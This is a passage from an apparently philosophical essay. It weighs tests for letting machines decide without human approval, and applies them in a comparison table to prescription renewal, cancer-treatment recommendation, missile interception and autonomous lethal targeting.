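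Kathryn's score turned out to include medicine for a pet. She could have explained this, but the hospital discharged her without giving her the chance. The system therefore failed to track her reasons even though a person made the final decision.

Applying the tracking condition to medicine changed whose reasons count. A weapon has to track the reasons of the people who use it, within the law. It must recognize an enemy's surrender, but it is not meant to serve the enemy's wish to live. A medical program has to serve the patient, so it can fail the condition even when it does exactly what the hospital wants.

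### Whether someone must own the choice

*Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review, concludes that people must keep ultimate authority in both clinical treatment and military operations, because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible consequences. If ultimate authority means approving each decision, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a captain who sets a gun to fire automatically is still accountable for what it shoots. The rule also makes no distinction between prescribing hay-fever tablets and ordering air strikes, although the stakes are very different.

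*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues more narrowly that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if human experts agree that the machine's decision is right. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) defends nearly the opposite view of some dilemmas in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Danaher argues that leaving such a choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden, and that it may be good that nobody is responsible.

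A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might well be grateful to be spared the burden of choosing between them. But the same reasoning would let an army spare its officers the burden of deciding whom to kill, and that burden is one thing that might make an officer hesitate. Danaher's argument is much better suited to choices that someone has to make than to killings that could be avoided.

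### The tests applied to four cases

The table shows, for four cases, whether each test would let a machine decide without a person approving that decision. In the first case, a program renews a low-risk drug for a patient whose condition is stable. In the second, a program chooses between cancer treatments that differ in how long patients live and how much they suffer. In the third, a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile over open sea. In the fourth, a weapon searches a town for enemy fighters and kills those it finds.

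| Test | Renewing a stable prescription | Choosing cancer treatment | Intercepting a missile | Selecting a person to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing people want to decide (rejected by Moor) | Yes, few people want the task | No, many patients want a say | Yes, if the crew is glad to hand it over | Yes, if soldiers would rather not choose |
| Nothing people decide better (rejected by Moor) | Depends on a comparison of outcomes | No, if patients judge their own priorities better | Yes, people are too slow | Unknown |
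| Nothing people can't override (rejected by Moor) | Yes, a pharmacist or patient can stop it | Yes, the patient can refuse | No, there is no time | No, once the weapon is out of contact |
| No setting of basic values (Moor's limit) | Yes | No, if it weighs longer life against comfort | Yes, people set the priority beforehand | No, if it weighs civilian deaths |
| Background oversight (Kuflik) | Yes, with regular audits | Yes, with regular audits | Yes, but reviewers have few firings to study | No, if nobody learns whom it killed |
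| Significantly better than people | Depends on a comparison of outcomes | No agreed measure of "better" | Yes, if it rarely fires at aircraft | No, on present evidence |
| Descriptions only (Robbins) | Yes, if people define "stable" | No, "best" is an evaluation | Yes, speed and course are descriptions | No, if it judges who is a threat |
| Tracking and tracing | Yes, if the patient's concerns can change the result | Only if the patient's values shape the choice | Yes, with narrow settings and a captain who understands them | No, unless it can recognize civilians and surrender |

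The tests conflict most over programs that recommend cancer treatment and ships' guns that shoot down missiles. Lives depend on both, so the stakes don't explain the conflict. Someone who cares most about being able to intervene will restrict the gun, because nobody can override it in time, whereas a patient can refuse the treatment a program recommends. Someone who cares most about values will restrict the cancer program, because choosing the best treatment requires judging how much nausea an extra month of life is worth, while the gun's decision involves a simple priority that almost everyone on the ship shares.

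Dividing the decision between the program and the patient settles much of the dispute about cancer treatment. If the program estimates survival and side effects and the patient weighs them, the arrangement stays within Moor's limit and passes Robbins's test, and people can compare the estimates with a doctor's. Of the tests not already ruled out, only Kuflik's would let the program make the whole choice, as long as someone audited it. But an audit that counted only survival could show excellent results even if many patients received treatment they would not have chosen, so the auditors would have to ask patients what they wanted.

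How much decision-making power to give the gun depends on where it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can gain control of a machine by changing its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. People likewise have more control over a gun on open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby. The Patriots' automatic mode was much harder to justify over Iraq in 2003, where friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

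The tests come closest to agreeing on whether a system may renew a prescription and whether a weapon may select people to kill. All of them could allow the renewal, though two require evidence about patients' outcomes that Utah's pilot has not yet produced. Only one clearly allows the weapon to select people, and only if soldiers would rather not choose. That is a good reason to reject this test, because it considers the soldiers' wishes and ignores the person who may die.

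The other tests count against the killing for different reasons, some of which could disappear. If a weapon proved much better than soldiers at recognizing fighters in a town, and investigators established whom it had killed, it could satisfy Kuflik's test and the rule about being better than people, and it might also satisfy tracking and tracing. Robbins would still object if the weapon judged who was a threat, and *Bearing the Moral Weight* would still require a person to take responsibility for the decision to kill. A government that opposes such weapons only because they are inaccurate should therefore expect to change its mind if they improve, but one that thinks a person must make this decision would have no reason to.
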